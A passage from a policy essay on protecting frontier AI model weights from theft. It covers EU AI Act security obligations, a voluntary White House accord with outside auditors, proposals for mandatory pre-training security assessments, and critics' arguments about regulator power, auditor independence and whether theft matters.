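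European law goes further. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give the models, and the buildings and machines they run on, an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories must state which attackers their security should stop. The list must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state, which is close to what SL3 covers, and any other attackers the company expects. A company that expects Chinese intelligence to target it should arguably plan for that too, but the code doesn't require SL4 or SL5. The code, unlike SB 53, counts copying the weights as a serious incident in itself, which companies should report to the EU's AI Office within days.

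The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. It is unclear whether the auditors will check how the companies protect their model weights. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. If they leave out theft, an auditor could approve a company without looking at its cluster. Adding weight security to the standards would be the quickest way to get it independently checked at all six companies.

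### Should governments require more?

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to". According to Faisal, she also saw a mismatch between how the companies talk about danger and what they spend on cybersecurity. Rosen put more weight on what the government should provide, such as classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. The two positions are complementary, because it would be unreasonable for the government to require a company to stop foreign spies while withholding what it knows about them. It may still be withholding that information, since the NSA's guidance is missing.

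Amodei also wants binding rules that would require a company to assess its security before training a new frontier model or using one internally, instead of waiting until release. This timing is right because a thief can steal a model as soon as the first good checkpoint exists. Government agencies or licensed testers would then examine the company, and regulators could block training if they found the risk unacceptable. The tests would include red-team attacks on the protection of weights and algorithmic secrets, according to a summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Amodei argues that voluntary commitments aren't enough because one careless company could endanger the public even if all the others behaved well, and he is clearly right about this in the case of theft.

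His critics suspect his motives. A hostile opinion piece in Hot Air argues that the outside evaluators would come from a movement with close financial and personal ties to Anthropic, so the company would in effect be regulating its rivals. The piece exaggerates in claiming that Anthropic and its associates control all the relevant institutions. But an auditor should be independent of the company it audits and of that company's investors, and a law could require that independence. The problem is also easier to avoid in security than in other parts of AI safety, because many penetration testers have no connection to the AI industry.

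Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects to the regulator's power instead. He says that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could shut it down, and that big companies with many lawyers would write the rules to suit themselves. This is a good argument against giving one agency broad discretion to stop training. It has less force against a narrow rule requiring a company to keep its weights on a few monitored systems and let an independent team try to steal a dummy copy. Such a rule could also exempt small developers.

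Mowshowitz, a writer who supports regulation, has the more practical worry that companies could easily game required reports and audits. He also notes that evaluators haven't received quite the employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Deep access is a particular problem in security audits, because a foreign service could recruit any auditor who has it. The companies could deal with this by having auditors work on site, under the same two-person rules as the staff.

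The best argument for voluntary action is that it can start immediately. Anthropic delayed its model and restricted its clusters even though no American law required it to do either. Attack Surface AI suggests that companies jointly promise to secure internal models against OC4 attackers when those models are more dangerous than anything they sell to the public. This would cover versions without safeguards and models trained to misbehave for research. Fewer people need to use these models, so a company could secure them more tightly without disrupting everyone's work. But Attack Surface AI also says that voluntary action has limits, and how well a joint promise works depends on whether the company most tempted to break it keeps it.

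Theft may matter less than all this suggests. If Chinese models are only six to 12 months behind, a stolen American model would give China abilities it would soon have anyway. Chinese companies can also learn from American models by distillation. If so, slowing American research to prevent theft could reduce the United States' lead more than the thefts would.

This argument is persuasive for an ordinary model already on sale, since a thief gains little that he couldn't get by asking it questions. It is much less persuasive for an unreleased model, which outsiders can't query, and six months is a long time to have a hacking tool that finds flaws nobody else can find. A state could also steal each new model and stay level with the leader, instead of catching up once. The gap with China is also irrelevant to what North Korea or a criminal buyer could do with the weights.
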